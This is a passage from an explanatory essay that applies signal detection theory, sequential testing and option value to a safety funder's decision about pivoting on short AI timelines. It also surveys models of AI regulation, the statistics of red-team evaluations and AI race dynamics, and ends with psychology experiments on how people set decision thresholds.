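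But a funder that chose error rates of 10% because they seem reasonable would wait far too long. Starting from a base rate of 20%, it would pivot only when the probability of a short-timeline world reached 69% and stop watching only when it fell below 2.7%. The boundaries in the earlier table are much closer together because they are based on the costs. At each point, the funder compares its expected loss from deciding now with its expected loss from looking again. A higher delay cost brings the boundaries closer together, a higher miss cost moves both down, and a higher false-alarm cost moves both up. The space between them resembles the "wait-and-monitor" zone in Kaivanto's model of AI regulation.

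Wald's lower boundary suits a factory better than a funder, because an inspector cannot retest a batch once it ships, while a funder that stays this year can reconsider next year. The funder in the example needs a lower boundary only because it freezes its budget while it waits. If it kept paying for slow research instead, delay would hurt it only if it later pivoted, so staying while watching would never be worse than staying for good, as long as watching was free. At a delay cost of 0.6, such a funder should pivot if the probability is above 28% and otherwise keep watching.

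### When the pace of AI changes

Wald's test assumes that every score comes from the same world, but the pace of AI progress might change partway through. Bengio and colleagues think that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. A funder that multiplied all its likelihood ratios since 2020 might take years to notice an acceleration, because the old scores, which correctly reflected ordinary progress, would outweigh the new ones.

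Detecting such a change soon after it happens is the subject of quickest change detection, which also began in factories. Walter Shewhart's control chart raises an alarm when a single measurement falls outside set limits. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, explain that it can be very slow to detect small changes because it ignores earlier measurements. E. S. Page's alternative, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

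new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + ln(likelihood ratio of the new score))

The likelihood ratio compares how probable a score is under accelerated progress with how probable it is under ordinary progress. If d′ is 1, the logarithm of the ratio is the score minus 0.5. The table uses seven invented scores.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
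| Running total | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.9 |

With an alarm threshold of 3, the funder pivots after the seventh score. A control chart with a limit of 2.5 would have missed the run of high scores, because no single score exceeds 2.5. The total never falls below zero, so a long period of ordinary progress can't create a deficit that new evidence must first make up. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) points out that using past observations helps most when the change is small.

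A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that with a threshold of b, a false alarm takes at least e^b observations on average. A threshold of 3 therefore gives an average of at least 20 observations, or five years of quarterly scores. No other procedure with the same average time to a false alarm has a shorter average delay in the worst case.

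Unlike CUSUM, Albert Shiryaev's method needs a base rate, the probability ρ that the change happens in any given period. The funder tracks p, the probability that the change has already happened. Each period, it first adds (1 − p) × ρ to p, because the change may have just occurred, and then updates the result on the new score by Bayes' rule. It raises the alarm when p crosses a threshold. If ρ and the curves are right, this method gives the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm.

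Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated it with a d′ of 1 and a ρ of 1%.

| Alarm when p reaches | Probability of a false alarm | Average delay, in observations |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 6.9 |
| 90% | 5.9% | 8.9 |
| 99% | 0.56% | 13.9 |
| 99.9% | 0.056% | 18.6 |

These delays matter more when scores arrive less often. Seven scores take seven months to collect if they arrive monthly, but almost two years if they arrive quarterly. Fourteen quarterly scores take three and a half years, which is longer than the three years that define the funder's short-timeline world. A funder that insisted on 99% certainty from quarterly evidence of this quality would usually detect the acceleration too late to use the information.

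Weak evidence makes the delay much longer. Each tenfold reduction in the probability of a false alarm takes about 4.5 more observations at a d′ of 1 and about 17 more at a d′ of 0.5, because the information in each score is proportional to the square of d′. In one of Veeravalli and Banerjee's examples, the average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation. The change is invisible on a graph of the data, and Shiryaev's method takes about 500 observations to detect it.

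To choose a threshold, the funder must decide how many periods of delay would be as bad as one false alarm. If the answer is 10, the 80% threshold is the best of the four in the table. If it is 100, the 99% threshold is slightly better than the 90% one. An organisation may find this easier to estimate than the total loss from a miss, since it can ask what it would lose by starting a particular project a month later.

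The theory counts any alarm before the change as false, even if the change follows soon after. But for a funder, pivoting three months before an acceleration might be the best possible outcome, since its new projects would be ready in time. The simple versions of the theory also assume that the observer knows what scores look like after the change, which the funder would have to guess.

### Which choice can be undone

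If no more evidence is coming, the funder should pivot, because its expected loss is 0.80 if it pivots and 1.00 if it stays. Suppose instead that it can never undo a pivot, but can stay for now and pivot after seeing its first score. Its expected loss from staying falls from 1.00 to 0.55, plus the expected loss from the delay. Staying is better as long as the delay adds less than about 1.26 units of loss in a short-timeline world.

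The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible action. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, introduced the idea in 1974. Arrow and Fisher used the example of deciding whether to develop a wilderness area. A society that preserves the area can still develop it later, but one that develops it cannot get the wilderness back if it turns out to be more valuable than expected.

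The idea favours whichever choice leaves the other one open, which is not always delay. Another funder might have the same base rate, a false-alarm cost of 1 and a miss cost of only 2. If no more evidence is coming, it should stay, because staying has an expected loss of 0.40 and pivoting has one of 0.80. But if an AI company is choosing outside advisers this month and will not do so again, a funder that stays permanently loses the chance of quick work, while one that pivots can return to slow research after seeing its next score. Pivoting first then has an expected loss of 0.32, plus any expected loss from the temporary pivot itself. The funder should pivot now if a temporary pivot would add less than about 0.1 units of loss in a long-timeline world.

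Environmental economists have studied cases in which acting and waiting are both hard to undo. Pindyck, in *Irreversibilities and the timing of environmental policy*, considers a government that may have to spend money it cannot recover to prevent damage it cannot repair. The unrecoverable spending is a reason to wait, and the irreparable damage is a reason to act sooner. Narain and Fisher (2000) describe two outcomes to avoid: having a large stock of pollution-control equipment when the damage proves negligible, and having a large stock of permanent pollution when it does not.

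The prospect of learning more does not always favour delay. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) models people who consume something that may harm them later, while scientists gradually learn how harmful it is. Expecting this progress leads them to cut back earlier only if their "prudence", which measures how strongly risk makes them save, is more than twice their aversion to risk. The funder in the example minimises its average loss, so whether it should wait depends only on the losses, the probabilities and which choices it can reverse.

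People who favour acting on short timelines often argue that quick work is the more flexible choice. If timelines turn out to be long, people can still do the slow work later, but they cannot do the quick work after the milestone has arrived. This is a good argument for redirecting next year's uncommitted grants. It is a much weaker argument for closing long-running programmes, because some slow work needs many years in sequence and cannot be rushed.

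### Moving part of the budget

A partial pivot reduces the harm from either error. In the earlier example, moving half the budget led to a loss of 1.5 units in a short-timeline world and 0.2 in a long-timeline one. Splitting the budget also lets the funder start some quick work now and decide about the rest when more evidence arrives.

The table gives a funder's losses over 100 decisions at a base rate of 20%. The funder expects its first score, with a d′ of 1, in six months. A funder that holds back its whole budget can move none, half or all of it once the score arrives. The loss from delaying half the budget is half the loss from delaying all of it.

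| Policy | If delay is free | If delaying the whole budget costs 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Move everything now | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Move half now and leave the rest in slow work | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| Move half now and hold the rest for the score | 40.7 | 46.7 |
| Hold everything for the score | 39.8 | 51.8 |

If delay loses nothing, the funder should hold the whole budget, but the advantage is only 0.9 units. Moving half now and holding the rest becomes better once delaying the whole budget loses more than about 0.1 units. If that loss is 0.6, the funder should move half now and not hold the rest, because the score is no longer worth waiting for. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, likewise found that some conclusions about option value change when the choice is a matter of degree.

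These results leave out fixed costs. Suppose moving any money means hiring specialists in a new field, which costs the same whether the funder moves half its budget or all of it. If no more evidence is coming, moving half is best at probabilities from 5% to 35% when there is no fixed cost, but only from 19% to 35% when the fixed cost is 0.5 units. If the fixed cost is above about 1.1 units, moving half is never best, and the funder should move everything or nothing.

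Fixed costs matter even more if the funder has to pay them each time it expands. In *Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels*, Viscusi (1988) found that irreversibility normally favours starting with a smaller policy than one would choose without considering the future. A fixed cost of adding to the policy later can reverse this and favour a larger start. A funder that can add one grant at a time can therefore start with a small pivot, but one that would have to recruit a new team for every expansion may do better to wait until it has enough evidence to justify moving a large amount at once.

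## Formal models that apply the theory to AI policy

The funder's numbers are invented. Several researchers have applied signal detection theory to decisions made by doctors, regulators and AI companies. Their models show how the rule behaves with more realistic costs, but some of their results depend on features that a safety organisation's decision lacks.

### How far values should move a standard of proof

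In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid moral judgements, because how sure they should be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should want stronger evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Later philosophers developed the argument without saying how much stronger the evidence should be. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) uses signal detection theory to calculate this.

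Their first example is a tuberculosis test with a d′ of 1. They take an earlier medical study's estimate that missing a case is 400 times as bad as a false alarm and apply it to three places with different rates of the disease.

| Place | Base rate | Critical likelihood ratio (β) | False-alarm rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.05% | 5.0 | 2% | 14% |
| Romania | 0.12% | 2.1 | 10% | 40% |
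| Lusaka province, Zambia | 0.87% | 0.28 | 78% | 96% |

The disease is so rare in America that the best threshold there misses about six cases out of seven, even though a miss is 400 times as bad as a false alarm. An argument for pivoting is therefore incomplete if it mentions only how terrible a miss would be.

Kaivanto and Steel conclude that base rates matter much more than costs, partly because raising the probability of one state lowers the probability of the other. If the funder's base rate doubles from 20% to 40%, the odds against a short-timeline world fall from 4 to 1.5, so β falls by more than half. Doubling the miss cost only halves β. But this extra effect almost vanishes when the base rate is tiny, as it is for tuberculosis. The base rate has the larger effect in the table mainly because it varies 17-fold between the three places while the costs stay fixed. A funder might be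 unsure whether its base rate is 10% or 50%, which changes the odds by a factor of 9, and whether its cost ratio is 2 or 50, a factor of 25. The costs would then matter more than the base rate.

The second example, lead poisoning, uses costs in dollars. A poisoned patient costs $4,361 if the test detects the poisoning and $6,159 if it does not. A healthy patient costs $63 if the test is negative and $168 if it gives a false alarm. The miss cost is therefore $1,798 and the false-alarm cost is $105, a ratio of 17. With a base rate of 12%, β is 0.43. At a d′ of 1, the best threshold gives false alarms for 64% of healthy patients. The false-alarm rate falls to 5% only when d′ reaches about 3.7.

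A safety organisation could lay out its costs in the same four entries, but it could not fill them in the same way. The medical researchers had a national prevalence figure and could add up treatment costs and lost human capital, whereas nobody has an equivalent prevalence figure for short AI timelines.

Kaivanto and Steel also run the calculation backwards, starting from the convention that a scientific result is "significant" if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. This fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%. At a d′ of 1, that rate is the best choice only if β is about 3.1. For the funder's base rate of 20%, that β would mean a miss is only 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and for a base rate of 2%, 16 times as bad. Some philosophers have argued that the 5% convention is too strict whenever misses are much worse than false alarms. Kaivanto and Steel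 reply that the convention can still be right, or even too lenient, if most of the hypotheses scientists test are false.

They distinguish the values that would justify a threshold from the motives of the people who use it. An organisation that waits for statistically significant evidence of short timelines may never have thought about how bad a miss would be. The calculation shows what the organisation would have to believe for waiting to make sense.

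### Restrict, permit or wait

Kaivanto later applied the theory to AI regulation, where two principles compete. Under the precautionary principle, as governments adopted it at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Under the innovation principle, governments should take account of the useful technology that their rules might prevent. Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible, because a regulator can follow both by weighing the losses from both kinds of error. Under the strong forms, some losses cannot be traded off against anything, which amounts to giving them infinite weight.

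In his model, a regulator sees a noisy measurement of harm. Under the null hypothesis, the new technology leaves the true level of harm unchanged. Under the alternative, the technology raises it. Restricting a harmless technology is a false alarm, and permitting a harmful one is a miss. The condition for the best cut-off is the same one that the funder uses, with all four costs written out:

β = (probability of harmless / probability of harmful) × (cost of false alarm − cost of correct permission) / (cost of miss − cost of correct restriction)

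If β is low enough, the cut-off lies so far to the left that almost any score would lead to a restriction, so the regulator should restrict at once, without waiting for another study. It should permit the technology at once if β is so high that almost no score would lead to a restriction. These two solutions lie at the top right and bottom left corners of the ROC graph, respectively. With finite costs and informative evidence, the best point never quite reaches a corner. Kaivanto therefore lets the regulator act as if it were at a corner when the probability of a score that would favour the opposite action is below a small tolerance. Otherwise, the regulator is in an amber zone, where it should wait and monitor.

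The next table applies his zones to the funder, replacing restriction with pivoting and using a base rate of 20% and a tolerance of 1%.

| d′ | Stay at once if the cost ratio is below | Pivot at once if the cost ratio is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 14 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 62 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 2,600 |

The amber zone widens quickly as the evidence improves. A funder with a cost ratio of 20 should pivot at once if its evidence has a d′ of 0.5, but should look at its score first if d′ is 1.

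"Wait and monitor" is a misleading name for the amber zone, because a regulator in that zone in Kaivanto's equations decides using the score it already has. The equations don't include delay as an option or assign it a cost. Being in the zone means that a funder's evidence could change its decision, but whether to collect more evidence is a separate calculation. For example, with a cost ratio of 5 and a d′ of 1, the funder is well inside the amber zone but should not wait for a second score if the delay would cost it more than 38% of the miss cost.

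Kaivanto accounts for the value of future evidence by adding it to the loss from a miss. A regulator that permits a harmful technology loses the chance to make the decision later with better science. This approach suits a technology that is hard to withdraw once people use it. But for a funder about to close a programme that took ten years to build, pivoting is the choice that is hard to reverse. The lost chance to decide later then counts against pivoting, so it raises the threshold instead of lowering it.

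Regulators can also put themselves in the amber zone by limiting what is at stake. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a product on a small scale under supervision, usually for about six months. These limits keep a mistake in either direction from doing extreme harm while the regulator learns what the product does. A funder could similarly move one small programme first, if six months of quick work would teach it something about the costs of moving the rest. The funder would not learn from this whether timelines are short.

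### What happens when people distrust the evidence

Kaivanto uses signal detection theory to explain political polarisation. Someone who does not trust the science treats its results as noise, so for them d′ is zero. Like the funder with worthless evidence, they should then follow a fixed policy. As a result, small differences in values produce opposite and permanent positions on whether to restrict AI.

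Organisations with different values can make more similar decisions when they trust the same evidence. For example, suppose two funders both assume a base rate of 20%, but one has a cost ratio of 5 and the other has a cost ratio of 3. If neither trusts any evidence about timelines, the first always pivots and the second never does. If both accept the same evidence with a d′ of 1, their criteria are 0.28 and 0.79, and they disagree only when the score falls between the two, which happens about 18% of the time. With a d′ of 2, they disagree about 6% of the time.

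This result also applies to safety organisations, because it does not depend on who is deciding. However, a permanent disagreement about pivoting does not prove a disagreement about values. Kaivanto does not mention this limit in his account of public distrust, but the expected costs he compares include the base rate, so people with the same values can still disagree. For example, two funders with identical values and a cost ratio of 5 would disagree about whether to pivot if their base rates were 15% and 20%, because the action probability of 16.7% lies between them.

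### Costs belong to a particular intervention

Kaivanto insists that a regulator must name a specific intervention before asking whether to take precautions, because the harm from a mistake depends on what the regulator does. His example is the international phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. Some of the substitutes proved toxic in animal tests, some contributed to global warming, and some were many times more expensive, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. A different replacement would have had different harms and therefore a different threshold. A regulator considering several interventions should work out the harm from each one and from each combination, since two measures together may do more or less harm than the sum of their separate harms.

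The requirement applies to a pivot, so an organisation cannot set a threshold for acting on short timelines until it specifies what it would stop and what it would start. If timelines proved long, moving money from university courses to a public campaign for a pause would do different damage from moving it to advising AI companies. The campaign might, for example, harm the organisation's reputation and hamper its later work. The two pivots could therefore have different action probabilities even though both respond to the same evidence.

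One step in Kaivanto's treatment of costs does not hold up. He writes that the direct cost of carrying out an intervention does not enter the condition for the cut-off, and he leaves that cost to a later comparison of total costs and benefits. But a regulator pays this cost whenever it restricts a technology, whether or not the technology is harmful. The cost therefore belongs in both the false-alarm and the hit entries. Kaivanto puts the new hazards that an intervention creates in exactly those two entries, and notes that they make immediate restriction harder to justify. Direct costs work in the same way. If the cost of acting is k, then:

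action probability = (false-alarm cost + k) / (false-alarm cost + miss cost)

The cost k raises the false-alarm cost and lowers the miss cost by the same amount, so it raises only the numerator of the fraction. For the funder, a k of 1 raises the action probability from 1/6 to 2/6, as in the earlier example of a disruptive pivot.

The later comparison of costs and benefits would reveal the omission at a corner, where the regulator acts whatever the score, but it would not correct the criterion in the amber zone. If the funder left out its disruption cost of 1 unit, it would use a criterion of 0.28 instead of the best one, 1.19. Counting the disruption, it would then lose 81 units over 100 decisions instead of 65. A funder that never pivoted would lose 80, so the omission would eliminate the benefit of having evidence.

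A cost drops out only if the decision-maker pays it regardless of the decision. Kaivanto and Steel's formula contains one such cost, the price of running the test. Similarly, a funder that commissions a study of AI progress pays for the study whether or not it then pivots. Redundancy payments do not drop out, because the funder owes them only if it closes a programme.

### Whether general-purpose AI has costs that anyone can list

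Kaivanto thinks his model works for particular uses of AI but not for general-purpose models, which can write text, produce images and carry out tasks across the internet. A regulator assessing an AI system for reading medical scans can list who will use it and what could go wrong, but the uses of a general-purpose model are open-ended. Careless users may apply it badly, criminals may use it for fraud or take over other people's accounts, and anyone may combine it with other tools. Kaivanto concludes that nobody can identify all the possible interventions and error costs, so signal detection theory cannot justify putting such models in a sandbox.

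A pivot avoids part of this difficulty because the funder knows which programmes it would close, so it can at least list what a false alarm would damage. The loss from a miss is harder to estimate. It depends on what quick work would achieve while AI research was becoming automated, which in turn depends on how people and companies use general-purpose models.

But a decision does not require exact costs. If the funder puts the probability of a short-timeline world at 30%, it should pivot when a miss is more than 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and a rough range for that ratio may be enough to decide. Kaivanto's argument shows that a regulator cannot calculate a precise cut-off for general-purpose AI, but different plausible costs could still lead to the same decision.

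He also expects opposing interest groups to dispute the costs, the tolerance and how well the evidence separates harmful technologies from harmless ones. A government has to defend its numbers to all of these groups, while a private funder can choose numbers that reflect its own mission, although its staff and grant recipients may still object.

### How many clean tests are enough

Developers look for dangerous behaviour in a model by red-teaming it, or trying to provoke it into harmful outputs. If the testers find none, the model may be safe, or they may have run too few tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many tests a developer needs from how serious a miss and a false alarm would be.

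Kaur compares an unsafe model, which produces a harmful output with probability p on each test, with an acceptable one that does so half as often. If n independent tests produce no harmful output, the likelihood ratio in favour of the unsafe model is:

likelihood ratio = ((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ

When p is 1%, each clean test multiplies the odds of an unsafe model by about 0.995. The developer should release the model once the likelihood ratio falls to:

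1 / (loss ratio × prior odds of an unsafe model)

The loss ratio is the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. If it is 100 and the developer starts with even odds, the likelihood ratio must fall to 1/100, which takes the following number of clean tests.

| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 915 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 |

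Each tenfold drop in the harm rate requires about ten times as many tests. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for the first row only. A clean result on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 adversarial prompts, has a likelihood ratio of 0.07 if the harm rate is 1%. If the harm rate is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, which barely changes the odds.

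The number of tests needed also depends on the base rate. If the developer began with a 20% probability that the model was unsafe, 639 clean tests would be enough in the first row. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, but real prompts often come in families built from one template. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of 0.1 within each, Kaur estimates that a suite carries only about 29% of the information that its size suggests, so the developer would need roughly 3,100 tests instead of 915.

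Skilled testers can do far better than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 1/9, and three together have a ratio below 1/100. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, a failure has a likelihood ratio of only 2/3. Developers often report an attack's success rate, but that rate alone cannot distinguish these two campaigns. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) presents a related model in which the chance of detection depends on how severe a danger the test looks for.

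A funder can use Kaur's formula to work out how long a period without news should reassure it. Suppose some sign of automated AI research would appear in any given month with a probability of 10% in a short-timeline world and 5% in a long-timeline one. Each quiet month then multiplies the odds of a short-timeline world by 0.947. The funder in the example, with a β of 0.8, would need 5 quiet months before staying became the better choice. A funder with a cost ratio of 100 that started from even odds would need 86, or more than seven years. The three-year limit would have passed by then, so the funder would already know whether timelines were short.

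A developer that needs more evidence can run more tests this week, whereas the funder has to wait months. The developer can also try its procedure on a model it knows is dangerous, to measure how often the procedure detects the danger. Kaur treats this check as essential, since without it nobody knows how much to trust a clean result. A funder can't check its indicators this way, because it has no world in which timelines are known to be short.

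### Two competing laboratories with private warnings

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (Bova, 2026) considers two competing AI laboratories, whereas the decision-makers discussed so far have acted alone. Each laboratory has a private system for detecting an approaching danger, and decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

Bova finds that competition can keep both laboratories' thresholds too high. Each fears falling behind if it acts, so even a compelling warning doesn't lead them to act together. He calls this a hysteresis trap, where "hysteresis" means that a system stays in a state because of its history.

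Invented numbers can illustrate the formula for the cost of acting. Suppose each laboratory has a false-alarm cost of 1 and a miss cost of 5. It would lose a further 2 units of market position if it acted and its rival did not, but would gain nothing if only its rival acted. Each laboratory would then act if it put the probability of danger above 17% and expected its rival to act, or above 50% if it did not expect its rival to act. If both put the probability at 30%, each would act alongside the other, but neither would act alone. If a laboratory could also overtake a rival by not acting when the rival did, even a promise to act together might not hold.

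Bova's second result is that a laboratory's warning to a rival is most credible when the rival is already close to being able to verify the evidence itself. Credibility is a problem because a laboratory that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to share only its most alarming evidence, and the rival knows this. Suppose a warning system goes off 77% of the time when there is danger and 39% of the time when there is not, so a genuine warning has a likelihood ratio of about 2. If the laboratory also announced a warning half the time when its system was silent, the likelihood ratio of an announcement would fall to about 1.3. If it always announced one, the ratio would be 1, and the announcement would give the rival no information about the danger.

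Other models and experiments suggest that a race weakens the effect of evidence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a "warning shot", a limited disaster that makes everyone take the danger more seriously. In its model, the winner takes almost everything, so the pressure to deploy first remains even after the players revise their estimate of the damage. The disaster changes the race only if it leads to new payoffs, for example if developers become liable for harm. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development in a game of at least five rounds. In the experiment, falling behind led players to make unsafe choices.

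Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds that each laboratory bears only part of the danger it creates. In an illustrative model, three laboratories race through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, whereas a common rule would lengthen it to 69 months. Restraint by one laboratory alone does not slow the race, because the others gain as much from speed as before.

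A safety organisation is in a different position because its peers gain no commercial lead if it pivots and they do not. Its quick work can still be useful, and may even be more useful because fewer organisations are doing it. But competition for donors could recreate a weaker version of Bova's trap. An organisation might delay a pivot it believes in because its supporters would move their money to a peer still doing long-term work.

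The result about disclosure applies more fully. Organisations that want others to take short timelines seriously have a reason to publicise alarming measurements and leave out reassuring ones. Their peers should discount such announcements, and may then discount a well-founded warning. An organisation can reduce this problem by publishing all its measurements, with enough detail for others to check most of them.

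If the race models are right, AI companies may keep going at the same speed even after a warning strong enough to justify a funder's pivot. The funder should therefore not lengthen its timeline, or count on more time for slow research, merely because the warning was public.

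## Laboratory experiments on how people set thresholds

So far the funder has followed the theory exactly. Psychologists have tested whether people do the same when they can know how common each state is and what the penalty is for each error. People usually move the criterion in the right direction but not far enough, and they respond less to penalties than to base rates.

### Sorting dots for money

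Psychologists at the University of Texas at Austin paid eight people to sort dots on a screen into two categories, A and B, by position. Positions in each category followed a bell curve, and the curves overlapped, so nobody could be right every time. Everyone did a hard version (d′ of 1) and an easier one (d′ of 2.16). They first practised with equal base rates and equal rewards until their accuracy was within about 2 percentage points of the best possible, so later mistakes in placing the criterion were unlikely to come from misunderstanding the curves.

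The psychologists then changed the base rates, the rewards or both. In one condition, A was three times as common as B and any correct answer earned 2 cents. In another, the categories were equally common, but a correct A earned 3 cents and a correct B earned 1 cent. Wrong answers earned nothing. Either change raises the best β for answering B from 1 to 3, and the two together raise it to 9. People had 480 trials with immediate feedback and then 120 without. The table gives the median β they used in the last 120.

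| Condition | Best β | Median β if d′ = 1 | Median β if d′ = 2.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A three times as common | 3 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| A worth three times as much | 3 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Both | 9 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

The criterion's distance from the midpoint between the curves depends on the logarithm of β. On the hard version, the median person moved the criterion about 80% of the way to the optimum when base rates were unequal, but only 32% when rewards were unequal. On the easier version, the figures were 93% and 74%. Individuals varied a lot. With unequal rewards on the hard version, one person moved the criterion the wrong way and another moved it twice as far as necessary. Healy and Kubovy found the same general pattern in 1981, when they asked people to judge from a height whether it belonged to a man or a woman.

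Psychologists call this conservative criterion placement, meaning that the criterion stays too close to the midpoint. "Conservative" here does not mean reluctant to act, since the mistake would make a funder pivot too rarely if its best β is far below 1 but too often if its best β is far above 1.

In two further conditions, the base rates and the rewards favoured opposite categories. The more common category was worth a third as much as the rarer one, so the two offset each other and the best β was 1. On the hard version, people leaned towards the more common category in 15 of 16 cases.

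The funder's base rate and costs also push its threshold in opposite directions. If it weighted the odds and the costs as the median person did on the hard version, its β would be 1.8 instead of 0.8, and its criterion 1.09 instead of 0.28. It would then pivot in 46% of short-timeline worlds instead of 77%, and lose about 65 units over 100 decisions instead of 55.

### Why people stop short

People may value being right as well as earning money. With unequal rewards and a d′ of 1, the criterion that earns the most gives only 61% correct answers, while the most accurate criterion gives 69% but earns 11% less. With unequal base rates, the same criterion maximises both accuracy and earnings, so wanting to be right doesn't reduce earnings. This would explain why people respond better to base rates than to rewards. For the funder, the most accurate criterion is 1.89 and the least costly is 0.28.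 A compromise halfway between them would be 1.08, almost the same as in the previous example.

People may also adjust the criterion by trial and error and stop when further changes hardly affect their earnings. Busemeyer and Myung modelled this as hill climbing. Near the best criterion, earnings change more slowly at a d′ of 1 than at 2.16, so a hill climber should stop further from the best criterion on the hard version. In the dot experiment, a model based on this idea fitted six of the eight people better than a model in which they used the same criterion on both versions. But people might do better on the easier version just because it is easier. Testing them at a d′ of 3 would help separate the two explanations, because that task is easier than one with a d′ of 2 but has a flatter earnings curve.

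The two explanations suggest different remedies, and the Texas psychologists tried changing the feedback. They asked 140 students to diagnose two invented diseases, burlosis and namitis, from the height of a bar. Correctly diagnosing one disease earned three times as much as correctly diagnosing the other. Half of the students saw their earnings compared with those of a perfect diagnostician, and the other half saw them compared with those of the best achievable strategy, which often gives the wrong diagnosis. The two groups performed about equally well at first, but by the last 120 trials the second group earned significantly more. In a follow-up with eight people, comparison with the best achievable strategy helped significantly only when d′ was 1.

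An organisation reviewing an old decision can make either of the same two comparisons. It compares itself with a perfect forecaster if it asks whether timelines turned out to be short, and with the best achievable strategy if it asks whether pivoting had the lower expected loss given what it knew at the time. The experiments suggest that the first comparison would keep it too focused on being right.

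### Setting an alarm

In the dot-sorting experiments, the experimenters inferred people's criteria from their answers. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, had people set a threshold directly, which is closer to what an organisation does when it writes down its conditions for pivoting. Their first experiment gave 72 engineering students a simulated production line. A light turned red when a measurement of the raw material exceeded a threshold, which the students set with a slider. They knew that either 15% or 85% of products were faulty. They also knew the penalties, which were 120 points for a miss and 50 for a false alarm, or the reverse. They could take as long as they liked to decide and could move the slider after every ten products.

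Reversing the penalties should have changed β by a factor of 5.8, but the students changed it by a factor of only 1.6 on average. The change in the fault rate should have shifted β by a factor of 32, but they shifted it by a factor of about 7. Their response to the penalties did not get closer to optimal with practice.

One group also saw, for each slider position, how often a red light would mean a real fault and how often a green light would mean a sound product. These students adjusted almost perfectly to the fault rate but still barely responded to the penalties.

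A second experiment, with 57 students, compared base rates and penalties more directly. The best β fell from 5.6 to 0.42, a 13-fold reduction, either when the fault rate rose from 30% to 85% or when misses were penalized much more heavily than false alarms. Students who saw what the red and green lights would mean lowered their β 18-fold when the fault rate changed, but only 2.5-fold when the penalties changed.

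When the experimenters asked the students how they had chosen, they often said they aimed for about 95% confidence for one kind of event and about 85% for the other, fixed targets that did not depend on the penalties. All the students had taken statistics courses, so they may have been thinking of the 5% convention for statistical significance, although none mentioned it.

In the earliest study of this kind that Botzer and colleagues describe (Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen, 1998), people moved an adjustable warning threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time, yet they performed almost as well as people whose threshold a computer had set at the best value. Both results are possible if losses change little near the best threshold, as they do for the funder. Performing well is therefore weak evidence that someone understands how to set a threshold.

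People may also dislike alarms for reasons not reflected in the payoffs. In *Using warning systems with adaptable thresholds*, Wiczorek and Zirk (2019) found that users in a simulated computer security task preferred high thresholds to low ones. Being able to adjust the threshold still improved their performance.

Meyer and Kuchar list studies of industrial inspection, dental X-ray reading and military target detection in which people, like the students using sliders, adjusted their criterion too little. They also describe an experiment in which people listened for a faint sound while a light indicated when one was likely. The listeners changed their criterion in response to the light, but usually by less than they should have. When the light was highly reliable, though, they relied on it heavily and seemed to pay less attention to the sound, which was still the better evidence. By analogy,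 a funder might respond too little when an ordinary peer pivots and too much when a very well-informed one does.

### Missing what is rare

Airport screeners and radiologists look for targets that are very rarely present. In an artificial baggage-screening task, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) reduced the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of trials or fewer.

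People miss even rarer targets more often. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by people playing an airport-screening game. The game had 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found only 27% of these rare targets when they appeared, compared with 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

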